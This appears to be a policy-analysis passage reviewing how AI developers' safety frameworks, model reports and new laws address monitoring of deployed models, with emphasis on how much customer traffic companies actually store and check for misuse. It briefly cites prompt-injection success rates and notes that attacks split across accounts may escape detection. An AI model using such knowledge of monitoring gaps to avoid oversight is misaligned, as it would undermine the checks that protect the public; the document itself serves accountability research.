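Reviewers without private access can still examine what companies have promised to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. It uses 65 criteria, some weighted more heavily than others, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work or have worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

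Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. The table gives the results for the four parts of the assessment.

| Part | Examples of what it covers | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
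|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Looking for known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Stating how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and monitoring them over time | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Oversight and audits | 20% | 75% |

For these percentages, Stelling and colleagues scored whether a written commitment was present, without judging its quality. A company may monitor its customers more or less closely than its policy promises. The scores are also old for some companies, including Anthropic, which rewrote its policy completely in February 2026.

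Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Their policies concentrate on listed dangers, such as weapons and hacking, but don't set out a way to detect new ones. A company can test a model for a listed danger before release, but it will often learn about unexpected misuse from its traffic. If that misuse begins among customers whose text nobody stores, the company may learn of it much later, or from a victim.

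Under the study's method, a company should choose a measurable sign that risk has grown and state in advance how well its safeguards must work once that sign appears, rather than only promise to monitor for misuse. For example, a company could commit that once a model can help novices make known weapons, offline monitoring will cover 90% of requests and catch 80% of staged attacks (invented figures). Outsiders could then ask whether the company had met both targets.

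All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also expect a company to keep checking its safeguards after release, because safeguards may not perform as planned.

The reviewers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company might also reply that nuclear plants have had decades to learn from accidents, while AI companies are still working out what to measure. This reasonably explains the lack of targets for detection, which are hard to set, but it is less convincing for coverage, since a company can count how many of its requests it stores.

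The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than written policies. It had 33 indicators in six areas when Stelling and colleagues compared it with their own work. It helps people compare companies overall, but a grade that combines so many subjects can't show how much of its own traffic a company checks.

### From a test result to a claim about safety

Samadi compared eight release documents and found that the weaker ones left out important steps in the reasoning, such as how the company would monitor the model after release.

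In one of the stronger examples, OpenAI warned in its system card for o1 that its tests for dangerous capabilities gave a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting, extra tools or further training might bring out more ability. Companies could attach a similar warning to their misuse figures, since the number of cases investigators confirm is also a lower bound.

Samadi also praises Meta's report on Muse Spark for separating the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them. This makes Meta's reasoning easier to check, but it also requires Meta to show that the safeguards work and what its monitoring would detect once people are using the model. Short risk labels can make the reasoning harder to check. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because of its score for persuasion, and Samadi worries that readers will remember the label and forget how the company arrived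 at it. The same could happen with Anthropic's "very low" label.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others left out. But STREAM covers only tests, so a company could follow it fully without disclosing anything about how customers use its model.

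Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), a group of scientists advising governments, write in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. They attribute the gaps partly to the speed at which companies develop and release models, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and collect systematic data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD advise him.

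The group's best figures on attacks come from developers' tests. Attackers who get ten tries at prompt injection succeed about half the time, though that rate has been falling. These tests measure how well safeguards resist attacks, but not how often customers attempt them or what happens when an attack succeeds. Slower releases would give companies more time to collect that evidence, but companies still couldn't collect it from customers whose text they never store. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar problem with open-weight models.

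### How much of the criticism concerns observed traffic?

Very little outside criticism of AI developers' risk assessments addresses use that developers cannot observe. Most of it is about weak tests, vague commitments or missing information, and would apply even if a developer could read every request. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, for example, welcomes Anthropic's Risk Reports but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. That is a good reason to want outside reviewers, but it leaves open whether Anthropic's own records are complete enough to support its conclusions.

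Rep. Casar's office came closest to asking about coverage. In a letter about the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed, it complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the review covered.

A reviewer could ask the same about the months and customers behind Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. No reviewer in this section asked any company this about customer traffic, though thezvi and rud.is came close when they criticised the contractors' gap.

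Several things probably explain why. Companies rarely publish a rate of misuse, so reviewers have no figure to dispute. Customer traffic is also much harder to share with a reviewer than the questions in a staff survey. And many reviewers specialise in testing models, so they naturally ask about the tests.

### Why developers hold information back

Developers say they withhold information mainly to protect customers' privacy and trade secrets and to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to remove details about its training methods and partner organisations from Risk Reports. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes similar rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety. Google DeepMind reserves some disclosures for governments or other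 organisations when a model poses a serious public-safety risk that the company has not yet reduced.

Attackers could use some of this information. If a company announced that it missed 60% of attacks split across several accounts, more attackers might split their attacks. A coverage figure is less useful to them, because companies already publish their retention rules. An attacker who can read that a company stores no text under a certain contract gains almost nothing from learning that such contracts account for 20% of requests.

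Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold conversations than to withhold counts. A company can publish how many requests it stored without revealing what anyone asked. But if one customer sent most of the requests in some category, the count might reveal how much that customer uses AI.

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosure. Publishing coverage by route would reveal roughly how much of a company's business comes through Amazon or large enterprise contracts, which competitors would like to know. The company could instead publish ranges, or give the exact figures to a reviewer who publishes only a conclusion. METR has shown that the second approach can work by publishing an unredacted review that used private evidence and stated where that evidence affected its findings.

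Reviewers could start with Anthropic's internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced in April, about two months before its retention rule took effect, that it had completed this "comprehensive internal report", but the announcement doesn't include the findings. The report may well contain Anthropic's estimate of what it had been missing, which a reviewer could check without reading any customer conversations.

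Anthropic supports more disclosure in principle. In June, it proposed that governments require the leading developers to work with outside evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis (Anthropic, 2026).

### What do laws and standards require?

None of the main rules requires a developer to state what share of a model's use it monitors. The table compares two US state laws with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

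| | What it asks about use after release | Who receives the information | Must the developer state its coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Monitoring after release, by methods the developer chooses | Mainly the EU AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | The state; the public receives the developer's framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | The state; the public receives the developer's safety protocols | No |
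| NIST guidance | A plan for monitoring systems in use | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | No |

The EU's rules are the most specific about monitoring. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and according to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show that they comply by signing the Code. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office and agree to monitor their models after release. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and looking for signs of use in public forums and known malware. Developers of open-weight models could use the last method, since it needs no logs. The AI Office could also ask for coverage figures that a company doesn't want to publish.

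California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they face fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promised to check 90% of its traffic could be fined for checking 85%, but it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate monitoring."

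SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to monitor all its traffic, knowing that it didn't, could be violating this rule. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a company that accurately reported finding no misuse but didn't say how little it had checked.

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, which is usually 15 days. Both deadlines apply only to incidents that somebody has discovered, so a company with poor monitoring might report fewer than a careful one. The contractors' gap would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California either, because the law's definition mostly requires actual harm, and Anthropic found none.

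NIST gives the most useful guidance on how to word a claim. Samadi compares company reports against several NIST documents, including guidance on monitoring after release, but stresses that they aren't legal standards for private developers. In its draft guidance on testing models, NIST asks developers to explain what they intended to measure and to qualify the claims they make from the results. A developer that applied this to misuse would have to write something like "we found no weapons misuse in the 60% of requests we stored between March and August", and readers could then decide how much to infer about the other 40%.
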